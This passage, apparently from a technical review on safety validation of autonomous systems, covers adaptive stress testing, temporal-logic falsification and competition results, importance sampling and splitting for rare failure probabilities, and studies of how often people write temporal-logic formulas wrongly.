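Reinforcement learning found more likely collisions than tree search did, and in fewer steps. Tree search needed at least several hundred times as many steps in two cases, but only about twice as many in the other. The figures for tree search are averages multiplied by 100 to account for the repeated runs it needs. Some of tree search's lower rewards came from small amounts of sensor noise that it never removed.

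The last column matters more to the designer. From the first starting position, the pedestrian turned toward the car and walked into it. From the second, the pedestrian crossed almost normally and the car hit them because it did not monitor the area beyond the curb. A designer can fix that by extending the area the car monitors, but learns nothing from the other two cases. Koren and colleagues traced the problem to their definition of $E$ as any collision. They proposed restricting it to collisions the car was responsible for, which requires a formal model of blame.

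*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) took such a model from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone obeyed them. RSS uses speeds, response times and braking limits to calculate a minimum safe distance along the road and another across it. When the actual distances are both below these minimums, each party must respond properly, for example by braking at a given rate. The proper response depends on which distance fell below its minimum last, so a snapshot of the scene is not enough to judge whether a party responded properly.

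The new definition counted a collision as a failure only if the car had behaved improperly for more than a chosen share of the run. This is a condition on the trajectory, although a monitor that counts improper steps would turn it back into a failure set. The researchers also replaced the distance term in the reward with one based on the share of improper steps. They then trained an adversary with each reward, drew 1,000 disturbance sequences from each adversary, and kept those that ended in a collision.

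With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common kind of collision. In a typical example, it slowed down and the pedestrian walked into its side. With the RSS reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor noise kept it from stopping for a pedestrian directly ahead. The improvement partly follows from the design, since under the new reward only collisions with improper behavior counted as failures. But the results also show that the driving model had such faults and that the search could find them.

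In another run, the car braked hard and behaved properly at every step according to RSS, but still hit the pedestrian. A search restricted to blameworthy collisions would discard this run, even though a more cautious driver might have slowed down earlier. Whether a collision counts as blameworthy under RSS also depends on the chosen parameters, which here included a response time of zero.

In a second experiment, Corso, Du and colleagues kept the failure set and changed only the reward. Two cars approached a crosswalk with a pedestrian on each side. A run failed if the lead car came within half a meter of a pedestrian or the other car. The new reward gave extra points for failures unlike those already found. To compare two paths, the researchers divided each into the same number of segments and averaged the distances between the centers of corresponding segments.

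| Kind of failure | Original reward | With the dissimilarity term |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

Both searches ran for the same number of iterations, and each returned 25 failures. All 25 from the original search were versions of one event, in which a pedestrian approached a car that had already stopped. The failure set also contained the other two kinds, so a narrow list of results does not prove that the definition is narrow. But 15 of the 25 varied failures still gave the designer little to fix. The researchers left combining the two rewards for later work.

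Another way to avoid unhelpful collisions is to limit what the adversary may do. The survey by Corso and colleagues describes a method by Qin and colleagues that penalizes disturbances that break given constraints, so that simulated drivers obey traffic law while trying to cause a crash. Stanford AI Lab describes a later method for busier scenes, which pairs the tested car with each other road user, solves these smaller problems separately and combines the solutions with a neural network. The researchers then refine the result in the full scene, and have used the method to find failures with five road users.

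### Speed and engine revolutions

A collision cost can use meters throughout, but many requirements combine quantities with different units. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, give the example of a car that must go faster than 20 km/h whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm):

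$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}\big(\text{rpm}>4000\rightarrow\text{speed}>20\big)$$

At each moment, the robustness is the larger of $4000-\text{rpm}$ and $\text{speed}-20$. Consider three runs with constant values, scored first in rpm and then in thousands of rpm:

| Run | rpm | Speed | Score in rpm | Score in thousands of rpm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 60 | max(1000, 40) = 1000 | max(1, 40) = 40 |
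| B | 3,000 | 25 | max(1000, 5) = 1000 | max(1, 5) = 5 |
| C | 3,100 | 100 | max(900, 80) = 900 | max(0.9, 80) = 80 |

When engine speed is measured in rpm, runs A and B get the same score, even though B is much closer to the forbidden combination of high revolutions and low speed. The search would continue from C, the run with the highest speed. When engine speed is measured in thousands of rpm, B ranks best and C worst. The car and the requirement are the same in both columns.

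Zhang and colleagues call this the scale problem. It affects failure sets as well as temporal logic, whenever a failure set's margin function takes the larger or smaller of two quantities in different units.

When "and" joins two requirements, the score is the smaller of their two margins. Suppose a car must stay below 120 km/h and below 4,750 rpm. At 60 km/h and 4,500 rpm, the margins are 60 and 250, so the score is 60. A small rise in engine speed does not change the score, even though engine speed is already at 95 percent of its limit and the car's speed is only at half. For a similar pair of limits, *Causality-Aided Falsification* (2017) predicts that a conventional search will look only for violations of the speed limit.

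Taking the minimum over time also discards information. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) shows a run in which a car breaks limits on both speed and revolutions. Standard robustness depends only on the worst moment of the revolutions, even though the car is over the speed limit from second 20 onward. The paper instead averages over the violating parts of both signals, and a search using this measure found a more severe violation.

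Rescaling the signals to similar sizes, the obvious remedy, can make the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues tested a requirement that combined a speed limit with a limit of 4,780 rpm. They multiplied the speed signal and its limit by various factors, which does not change how the car behaves, and ran 30 searches for each of five speed limits. The table gives the average number of successful searches out of 30 for Breach, an established falsification tool, and for their own method.

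| Speed multiplied by | Breach | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 27.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 28.0 |

Multiplying the speed signal by 10 makes the two signals similar in size, yet Breach almost stopped finding failures. After the change, it mostly searched for inputs that would push the engine past 4,780 rpm, and no input can. Shrinking the speed signal helped because it directed the search toward the speed limit, which the car could break. A tester cannot know in advance which limit the car can break.

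Their method reduces the margins of the requirement's two parts separately instead of combining them. It treats the choice between the parts as a multi-armed bandit problem, like choosing between two slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round, it picks one part and tries to reduce that part's margin. The reward is the fraction of the original margin that the search has removed so far, so the units cancel out. The method usually picks the part with the better reward but sometimes tries the other. If the parts are joined by "or", the requirement fails only when both are false at the same moment, so the method measures one part's margin only at moments when the other is false.

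On 60 requirements in their original units, the bandit method had more successes on average than Breach in all 11 groups and took less time. Average successes out of 30 rose from 14.1 with Breach to 28.2 with the bandit method for the combined speed and engine limits, but only from 14.4 to 16.4 for one fuel-control requirement.

Other remedies aim to stop one signal from masking another. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) scales each score by the range of whichever part determined it. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) uses a ranking of constraints that needs no scales from the user, and reports that it more often finds inputs that meet several conditions at once. *Causality-Aided Falsification* uses engineers' estimates of how likely each violation is and includes them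 in the score. This can help when the engineers know the system well, but it may also steer the search away from failures they don't expect.

Rescaling cannot help with a condition such as "the car is in third gear", which is either true or false. A small change to the throttle usually leaves the gear unchanged, so the score doesn't show whether the change brought the run closer to failure. The stove robot has the same problem when failure means a fire, because every run without a fire gets the same score. The rule against three steps away in a row gives the search more guidance, because a run whose longest absence is two steps is closer to breaking the rule than a run whose longest absence is one step.

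### What the tools find in competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition that compares tools for testing and verifying systems that combine software with physical processes, using a common set of problems. Its falsification category uses temporal formulas with time bounds. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results for eight tools and for random search. Each made ten attempts to falsify a requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt.

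Three of the tools search in different ways. ForeSee addresses the scale problem by searching through the parts of the formula and working on a few at a time. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning and rewards each step according to how much it contributes to a violation. GLLMPro prompts GPT-5, a language model from August 2025, with the requirement and the scores of earlier runs, and asks it for new inputs.

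The table covers five requirements, with inputs that stay constant for fixed periods. Each cell gives the number of successful attempts out of ten, followed by the average number of simulations in those attempts.

| Requirement | Random search | ForeSee | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After shifting into third gear, a car stays in it for 2.5 seconds | 10 (1.5) | 10 (1.3) | 10 (13) | 10 (1.7) |
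| In a line of five cars, the last gap reaches 15 at least once in every 30 seconds | 10 (12.4) | 0 | 10 (4.2) | 10 (1.1) |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 | 10 (472.2) | 10 (252.4) | 10 (53.3) | 9 (316.7) |
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 8 (472.6) | 10 (30.7) | 10 (1) |
| In every 30 seconds, the last gap begins a 5-second stretch at 8 or more | 0 | 8 (522.8) | 8 (43.6) | No result |

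How hard a formula is to falsify depends less on its complexity than on how many inputs cause a failure and whether the score leads the search toward them. The gear rule places one temporal condition inside another, yet random search usually falsified it on the first or second try. The limit of 120 only requires the car to avoid a set of speeds, and random search never falsified it. An even simpler formula requires a signal in an artificial test model to stay below 20. Only one tool falsified it, in three of its ten attempts.

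In all ten attempts, GLLMPro's first simulation broke the speed limit. Its prompts kept the original signal names, such as "throttle" and "brake", so the language model probably just used general facts about cars. Such facts don't help with every requirement. On another requirement for the line of cars, with several nested conditions, GLLMPro succeeded in seven of ten attempts, whereas random search succeeded in all ten after an average of 37 simulations.

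Search results also depend on which inputs are permitted. One rule requires a car that has shifted into first gear to stay in it for 2.5 seconds. When participants could choose the form of the input signals, random search found a violation in one of ten attempts. With the prescribed form, it found one in all ten, after about 20 simulations on average. ATheNA, a tool that combines robustness with costs written by engineers, used only the engineers' cost for this rule. That cost favored heavy braking and first three throttle settings close to 35, 0 and 50 percent. With freely chosen signals, ATheNA found a violation in five of ten attempts, while ForeSee found one in all ten.

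Tools can also interpret the same formula differently. FalCAuN, another participant, examines signals only at selected moments, so it may report that an event never happened when it happened between two of those moments. The organizers could not confirm some of its counterexamples. They began checking results independently in 2021 and found configuration errors and differences in the calculations (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*, 2021).

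### When the search finds nothing

No tool in the 2026 competition reported a failure for a steam condenser whose pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of the run. This doesn't establish that the controller is reliable, because five years earlier Breach had falsified the same formula in 48 of 50 attempts by trying pulse-shaped inputs, as Ernst and colleagues report. The 2026 competition also included an artificial model that no tool falsified, and we can't tell from those results whether it has a failure.

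A tester can use random search to calculate how common failures might be. Ten attempts of 1,500 simulations give 15,000 runs. If one random run in 5,000 broke the speed limit of 120, the chance of seeing no violation would be $(1-0.0002)^{15{,}000}$, or about 5 percent. Random search found none, so we can be fairly confident that fewer than one random input in 5,000 causes a failure. GLLMPro found a failure immediately because it did not choose inputs at random. A driver who holds the pedal down isn't choosing inputs at random either, so we can't infer much from this bound about how often a real car would exceed the limit.

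This calculation does not apply to a guided search, because each run depends on the earlier ones. If the score is misleading, the search can miss failures that are easy to find with other methods. With the speed signal multiplied by 1,000, Breach succeeded in one of 150 searches, while the bandit method succeeded in 140 of 150.

Some tools try to estimate what share of all inputs would fail, even when they find no failures. Part-X, which belongs to the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox, does this with a statistical model of the robustness between tested inputs. In the results that Khandait and colleagues report, its 95 percent bounds on that share were both zero for the last requirement in the table, although other tools had falsified it. For another requirement on the line of cars, Part-X itself found failing inputs in nine of ten attempts with freely chosen signals, but its bounds were still zero to the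 printed precision. The statistical model can evidently miss a small region of failures even after the search has found it.

Testers can also measure coverage, or how thoroughly their runs fill the space of possible disturbances. One measure that Corso and colleagues describe is the radius of the largest ball that contains no tested point. The number of runs needed for high coverage grows quickly. If a car has two inputs that can change every five seconds, a 30-second test has 12 input settings, and trying every combination of three values for each takes $3^{12}$, or 531,441, runs.

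Covering the system's states often takes less effort, but the result depends on which states the tester counts. The single run "kitchen, away, fire" covers all three states of the stove model, but it does not test whether the robot can stay away for three steps in a row. For that rule, the tester has to measure coverage in the product of the model and the rule's monitor, where one step away and two steps away are different states.

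## Estimating the probability of failure under each definition

A falsifier pushes its runs toward failure, so the share that fail is not a valid estimate of how often the system would fail in use. Plain simulation draws disturbances from the disturbance model and counts the failures. It works with either definition because it only requires classifying each run as a failure or not.

The trouble is the number of runs. If the probability of failure is $\mu$ and the tester simulates $N$ runs, the typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of $\mu$, is

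$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{\mu N}}$$

In the stove example, the chance of a fire within three steps is 0.00239, and estimating it with a typical error of 10 percent of its value takes about 42,000 runs. Estimating how often the robot breaks the rule against being away for three steps in a row takes only about 4,100 runs, because the robot breaks that rule ten times as often as it lets a fire start. For a failure probability of one in a billion, the same accuracy takes about 100 billion runs, as Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) calculate in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*.

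### Making failures likelier and reweighting them

Importance sampling reduces this cost. The tester draws runs from a different distribution $q$, called the proposal, in which failures are common, and corrects for the change by weighting each failure:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(\tau_i)\,\mathbb{1}\{\tau_i\text{ fails}\},\qquad w(\tau)=\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}$$

If the proposal makes a failing run 100 times as likely as it really is, that run counts as one hundredth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every failing run that could really happen. A poor proposal can still make the estimate useless in practice, because a few runs with very large weights may dominate the sum.

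The best proposal distribution draws only failing runs, in proportion to their real probabilities, so $q^*(\tau)=p(\tau)/\mu$ for every run that fails, where $\mu$ is the probability of failure. Each run then has weight $\mu$, so a single run gives the exact answer.

The tester can generate such runs one step at a time. Let $p_k(s)$ be the probability of failing from state $s$ with $k$ steps left, as in the recursion for failure sets, and let $s_x$ be the state that disturbance $x$ leads to. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $x$ comes next, given that the run fails, is

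$$q^*_k(x\mid s)=d(x\mid s)\,\frac{p_{k-1}(s_x)}{p_k(s)}$$

The ideal sampler therefore draws each disturbance with probability proportional to its real probability times the chance of failing from the state it leads to. Each step multiplies the run's weight by $p_k(s)/p_{k-1}(s_x)$. Over the whole run, all the terms cancel except the first numerator, which is $\mu$, and the last denominator, which is 1 because the run has failed, leaving a weight of $\mu$. Corso, Kim and colleagues state the rule for systems in which the state and the disturbance determine the next state.

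For a fire within three steps, the ideal sampler uses these probabilities, with the real ones in parentheses:

| Current state | Steps left | to "in the kitchen" | to "away" | to "fire" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in the kitchen" | 3 | 0.377 (0.9) | 0.623 (0.1) | 0 (0) |
| "in the kitchen" | 2 | 0 (0.9) | 1 (0.1) | 0 (0) |
| "away" | 2 | 0 (0.5) | 0.329 (0.49) | 0.671 (0.01) |
| "away" | 1 | 0 (0.5) | 0 (0.49) | 1 (0.01) |

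The run "kitchen, away, fire" has a real probability of 0.001, and this sampler produces it with probability 0.623 × 0.671 = 0.418. Its weight is 0.001 / 0.418 = 0.00239, which equals the exact probability of a fire. The other two failing runs have the same weight.

The rule depends on the failure probabilities the tester is trying to estimate, so practical methods approximate it. Even a rough approximation can save many runs.

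### What the sampler has to remember

For a failure set, the ideal probabilities depend only on the state and the number of steps left, but for a temporal formula they also depend on the monitor's state, because it affects the chance of failing. With four steps left, the ideal sampler for the absence rule keeps the robot away with probability 0.95 if this is its first step away, and 0.98 if it is the second. A sampler that treats these two cases the same performs almost as well, since the ideal probability of keeping the robot away is high in both.

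Importance sampling that ignores the past loses more efficiency when the past determines which outcomes to make more likely. Suppose a hospital robot passes the same junction twice in each run, at times that vary. On each pass, it turns left into the isolation ward with probability 0.01, turns right into the nursery with probability 0.01, and otherwise goes straight. A run fails if the robot enters the isolation ward on the first pass and the nursery on the second, so the probability of failure is 0.0001.

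A sampler that uses the monitor's state sends the robot left on the first pass and right on the second. Every run then fails and has a weight of 0.0001, so one run is enough. A sampler that is given only "at the junction" has to use the same turn probabilities on both passes, which work best at one half each. A quarter of its runs then fail, and the tester needs about 300 runs for a typical error of 10 percent. Plain simulation would need about a million runs for the same error.

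The disadvantage of a sampler that ignores earlier turns grows with the length of the sequence required for failure. If a failure took ten turns, alternating left and right, only one run in 1,024 would fail with this sampler, and the tester would need about 100,000 runs. The estimate would still be correct on average.

The remedy is to give the sampler the product state, which combines the states of the system and the monitor. Corso, Kim and colleagues do something similar for scores that build up over a run, adding the running total to the state. They also include the time in the state of their test system, a pendulum that a controller tries to keep upright.

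### Learning a sampler

Early samplers often ignored the state. *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (2025) recounts how researchers proved that such a method is not optimally efficient for some chains of queues, which led them to samplers that depend on the state.

State-dependent Proposal Adaptive Importance Sampling (SPAIS), a method by Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, defines failure by a threshold on each trajectory's score. A neural network takes the current state and outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, from which the method draws the next disturbance. At each step, SPAIS divides the disturbance's probability under the disturbance model by its probability under the network's distribution. The trajectory's weight is the product of these ratios, because all other factors cancel.

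To train the network, SPAIS keeps a collection of trajectories and repeatedly uses the current sampler to propose replacements. It favors trajectories that are likely to occur in reality, are close to failure and that the sampler produces too rarely. It then adjusts the network so that the sampler is more likely to produce the trajectories in the collection. Few runs fail at first, so training replaces the hard threshold with a smooth curve so that near misses count a little. The final estimate uses the hard threshold.

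Delecki and colleagues compared SPAIS with plain simulation, a sampler that ignores the state, and the reinforcement learning method of Corso, Kim and colleagues. Each method had 50,000 runs per trial and ten trials per system. The last four columns give the average error as a percentage of a reference value from 10 million plain runs.

| System | Failure | Probability | Steps | Plain | Ignores state | Reinforcement learning | SPAIS |
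|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Leans more than 45° | 0.000020 | 20 | 81 | 53 | 47 | 6 |
| Car at a crosswalk | Hits the pedestrian | 0.000059 | 100 | 28 | 22 | 41 | 9 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Midair collision | 0.000022 | 40 | 54 | 26 | 91 | 18 |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | Hits the ground | 0.000066 | 200 | 74 | 113 | 94 | 9 |

SPAIS had the smallest error on every system. Its errors may be close to the smallest this experiment can measure, because ten million runs of the pendulum contain only about 196 failures, which gives the reference value a typical error of about 7 percent. The sampler that ignored the state pushed the pendulum to only one side and missed about half of the failures, so its estimate was about half the true probability.

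The comparison may be somewhat unfair to reinforcement learning. On a pendulum with the same failure probability, Corso, Kim and colleagues had an error of 51 percent with one sampler but 10 percent with two, each specializing in falls to a different side. They also found that their method did not work when there were many disturbances to control at once, so two samplers might not have helped with the F-16.

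In all four systems, failure means entering a set of physical states. The pendulum fails when its angle crosses a threshold, and the other three systems fail through a collision. SPAIS could instead use the negative of an STL formula's robustness as its score. None of the experiments involves a rule about order or duration, so they don't show how well the method would work with that score. For a rule of this kind, the network's inputs would have to include the monitor's state.

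Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) used a signal temporal logic (STL) formula in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, though the formula describes a failure set. A simulated car follows another at 70 km/h, and the formula requires that the distance between them never fall below 2 meters. When the front car brakes, the other has to detect it and brake too. The disturbances are detection errors, whose probabilities the researchers learned from a detector's performance on real traffic images. In each of ten rounds, their method ranked 100 runs by robustness and trained the sampler on the least robust.

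| Method | Runs | Failures | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector works half the time | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Detector works half the time | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned sampler | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The crude sampler in the middle rows produced the most failures but the worst estimates. Its crashes included missed detections even at distances where they made no difference, so those crashes were extremely unlikely in reality. The learned sampler caused missed detections only when the cars were close. A high share of failing runs therefore doesn't show that an estimate is good.

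The last figure has a standard error three quarters of its size, and nobody could check it by plain simulation. It also depends on the assumption that the detector's errors in successive images are independent once the main features of the scene are fixed. A detector that misses a car in one image may well miss it in the next, so the real probability could be far higher.

These methods all need a score to guide them toward failure, but some systems report only pass or fail. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) handles such systems by fitting a statistical model that predicts the chance of failure for untested inputs. The method chooses new tests where its predictions are uncertain, near the predicted failure boundary, or where failures are likely. The paper applies it to a neural network that detects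 runways, with two inputs, the glide angle and the distance to the runway. A long run with a new disturbance at every step has far more inputs, which makes such a model harder to fit.

The policy itself can also be random. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) change a language model's weights to make a rare output more likely, then correct the probability estimate for the change. They tested this on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. A language model chooses each word based on the preceding text, so the altered model can also use the history that a monitor would summarize.

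### Importance splitting

Another way to reach rare failures is to leave the probabilities alone and make copies of promising runs. This is importance splitting. The tester breaks the failure into a chain of easier events, $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_M$, each of which has to happen before the next, and estimates

$$P(\varphi_M)=P(\varphi_1)\,P(\varphi_2\mid\varphi_1)\cdots P(\varphi_M\mid\varphi_{M-1})$$

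*Verification of interlocking systems using statistical model checking* (2016) describes this for a chain of temporal formulas in which each formula implies the one before it and the last is the rare one.

Suppose the stove rule forbade 20 steps away in a row instead of three. On each trip out of the kitchen, the robot would break it with probability $0.49^{19}$, or about 1.3 in a million. To estimate this probability, the tester starts 1,000 runs at the first step away. In about 490 of them, the robot is still away one step later. The tester records this share, discards the other runs, and copies the remaining runs until there are 1,000 again. After 19 rounds of this, the tester multiplies the recorded shares to get the estimate. This takes 19,000 simulated steps and has a typical error of about 14 percent. Plain simulation would need about 39 million trips for the same accuracy.

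The absence rule suits this method because the robot approaches failure in many small stages. A fire starts in a single step from "away", which leaves only one stage in between. For collisions, the tester can define the levels by the distance between the vehicles. The tester can set these levels in advance or, as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) explains, choose them during the simulation by keeping a fixed share of the most advanced runs each time. According to *Model Checking as Control* (2015), the variance is smallest when every level is about equally hard to reach from the one before.

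Choosing a score raises the same problem of memory as importance sampling. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) defines the score on the product of the model and the formula's automaton. Its ideal score ranks unfinished runs by their probability of eventually producing the rare event, which is also the quantity that tilts the disturbances in the ideal sampling rule. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) finds that earlier automatic methods are ineffective when unlikely timing is what makes a failure rare, and derives a score that includes timer values.

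*SENTIL* (2026) presents a tool for checking STL formulas with probabilities attached. In collision avoidance scenarios with a failure probability of one in ten million, splitting on a GPU took 8.3 seconds, while plain simulation on a CPU took 4,200 seconds. An unknown part of this 506-fold speedup comes from the difference in hardware. The lowest probability the tool is reported to have resolved, using 54 levels, is two in a million. That is 20 times the failure probability in the speed test, so the estimate from the 8.3-second run may be inaccurate.

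### Probabilities without a time limit

All these estimates assume a horizon. For a system that keeps running, the choice of horizon can matter more than the choice of method. These are the probabilities for the stove robot, starting in the kitchen:

| Steps | A fire starts | The robot is away three steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0024 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
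| No limit | 1 | 0.94 |

Within three steps, the robot is ten times as likely to break the absence rule as to cause a fire. With no limit on the number of steps, a fire is the more likely failure. It is certain to happen eventually, but there is about a 6 percent chance that it starts first and the robot never breaks the rule.

A probability of 1 also doesn't reflect any improvement short of eliminating the risk. Suppose a designer cut the chance of a fire from 0.01 to 0.0001 for each step spent away. The average time until a fire would rise from 610 steps to about 60,000, but the probability of a fire without a time limit would still be 1. The probability of ever breaking the absence rule would rise from 0.94 to 0.999, because fires would end fewer runs before the rule was broken. A probability without a time limit is more useful if the system can also become permanently safe, for instance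 if the robot may turn off the stove. Otherwise, the analyst should state a time limit or report the average time to failure.

### What samples cannot settle

An unlimited time horizon also restricts what can be learned from samples, as Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove for reinforcement learning in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. They require the algorithm to be "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The user chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a risk $\delta$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the algorithm must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

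Such an algorithm exists for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is finitary, which means that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "The robot is in the kitchen for the first two steps" is finitary, while "the robot eventually reaches the kitchen" is not.

The reason is easy to see with two buttons. In one version of the world, each press of the first button opens the way to a goal with probability $p$, and each press of the second opens a trap with probability $p$. In the other version, the buttons are swapped. Neither the goal nor the trap has an exit, and otherwise nothing happens. An algorithm that has seen only presses without effect can do no better than guess. To choose correctly with probability $1-\delta$, it needs at least

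$$N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. With $\delta=0.1$, this is about 1,600 for $p=0.001$ and 1.6 million for $p=0.000001$. No number fixed in advance is enough for every $p$.

An analyst who defines failure as entering a set of states, without a time limit, faces the same obstacle as one who uses a temporal logic formula. The formula in this example, "eventually reach the goal", is plain reachability, and Yang, Littman and Carbin note that "never reach the trap" has the same problem. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently prove that no PAC algorithm exists for the general task of staying inside a safe set forever, and add that their proof can be adapted to reachability.

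Both theorems concern learning a policy, but a similar argument applies to measuring the failure rate of a fixed one. Suppose a system has run for a million steps without failing. Its chance of failure may be zero at every step, in which case it will never fail. But a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure at every step would also have a 99.9 percent chance of running that long without failing, and it will eventually fail with probability 1.

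Over a horizon of 1,000 steps, the two cases are nearly the same, because the second system fails with a probability of only about one in a million. A finite horizon also lets the tester simulate complete runs and get a guarantee that holds for any system. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,500 runs are enough to estimate the probability of failure to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence, whether failure is defined by a failure set or a formula.

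A guarantee without a horizon requires knowledge that samples alone can't provide. Alur and colleagues cite algorithms that require the smallest nonzero transition probability, the same kind of knowledge Fischer's monitor uses, and one that requires the set of possible transitions.

### Bounds from reachable sets

Sampling can also give an upper bound on the probability of failure instead of an estimate. Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) combine reachable sets with STL for this purpose in *pacSTL*. They simulate runs and enclose the states at each time step in an ellipsoid, so that the sequence of ellipsoids forms a tube. They then simulate new runs and count how many leave the tube. This gives a PAC guarantee that, with confidence $1-\beta$, a new run stays inside the tube with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

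Next, for each basic statement in the formula, such as "the height is at most 1.5 meters", an optimizer finds the smallest and largest margins within each ellipsoid. The rules for robustness combine these margins into an interval for the whole formula, which contains the robustness of every run inside the tube. If the entire interval is positive, the probability of failure is at most $\varepsilon$, with the stated confidence. If the entire interval is negative, the probability of failure is at least $1-\varepsilon$. If the interval contains zero, the result is inconclusive.

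Krasowski and colleagues applied this to a five-second simulation of a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone). The drone had to get above 0.85 meters within the first second and stay there, never exceed 1.5 meters, and at every moment either move slowly or turn slowly. They used 1,500 runs to build the tube and 1,500 to test it, with $\beta=10^{-9}$. For comparison, they bounded the robustness without a tube, using the same numbers of runs.

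| | pacSTL | Direct bound |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness interval | 0.035 to 0.131 | 0.063 to 0.120 |
| Largest share of runs outside it | 9.1% | 2.2% |
| Computing time | 0.4 s | 6.6 s |

Both intervals are positive, so at most 9.1 percent of runs fail by pacSTL's bound and at most 2.2 percent by the direct bound. But pacSTL's tube doesn't depend on the formula, so the designer can reuse it after raising the minimum height to 0.95 meters. The direct method would need new samples, and sampling took up most of its computing time. In a second test, Krasowski and colleagues shifted and rotated precomputed sets to monitor an approaching ship, and each evaluation took 82 milliseconds on average.

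The 9.1 percent bound is very conservative. When the researchers simulated another 150,000 quadrotor runs, all stayed within the robustness interval, so the true share outside it is probably below 0.002 percent. One reason for the gap is that a run can leave the tube without breaking the formula. Another is that the number of tests limits how low the bound can be. Even if all 1,500 test runs had stayed inside, the lowest possible bound at this confidence would have been about 1.4 percent, and a bound of one in a million would require about 21 million runs without an exception. The guarantee assumes that starting states and disturbances in use follow the same distribution as in the samples. For the quadrotor, it covers only the states at quarter-second intervals.

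## How often each kind of definition is written wrongly

Every search, estimate and bound takes the definition of failure as given, so if it is wrong, a tester can run millions of simulations on the wrong question without noticing. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) quotes the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's view that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, not implementation errors". Several experiments measure how often people get temporal formulas wrong, but the evidence on wrongly written failure sets is mostly a few individual cases.

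### Writing and reading formulas

Researchers often recommend temporal logic as readable. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), for example, cites how easily STL can be converted into ordinary language. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic was interpretable, none of which had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors.

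*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested people who had already studied or used LTL. Participants translated single-sentence requirements into LTL and LTL formulas into English. The requirements described very simple systems, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues) later repeated the exercise with other groups, including beginners. The table gives the share of wrong answers. The groups did not all get the same questions, so small differences between rows mean little.

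| Group | People | Wrong when writing LTL | Wrong when reading LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2021 | 57 | 47% | 23% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 29 | 28% | 15% |
| Logic students, 2022 | 11 | 47% | 24% |
| Embedded-systems students, before a lecture on LTL | 31 | 66% | 48% |
| Embedded-systems students, after the lecture | 24 | 63% | 39% |
| Students of self-programming agents, 2023 | 22 | 21% | 16% |
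| Students of self-programming agents, 2024 | 18 | 25% | 16% |
| Researchers at a symposium on temporal logic | 24 | 34% | 20% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them for every group, and an analyst has to write one to define failure. The symposium researchers may have rushed, since they had 15 minutes set aside for the survey. In practice an analyst would also have tools for checking the formula. But real requirements are much longer than one sentence about three lights.

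The formula $\text{red}\rightarrow\mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{X}\,\text{red}$ means that if red is on at the first step, it is on at the fourth. Four of the researchers in the 2021 group got it wrong, typically by reading it as a rule for every step, although it contains no "always". In the later study, three students took a similar formula to mean that the light stays on for the next three steps.

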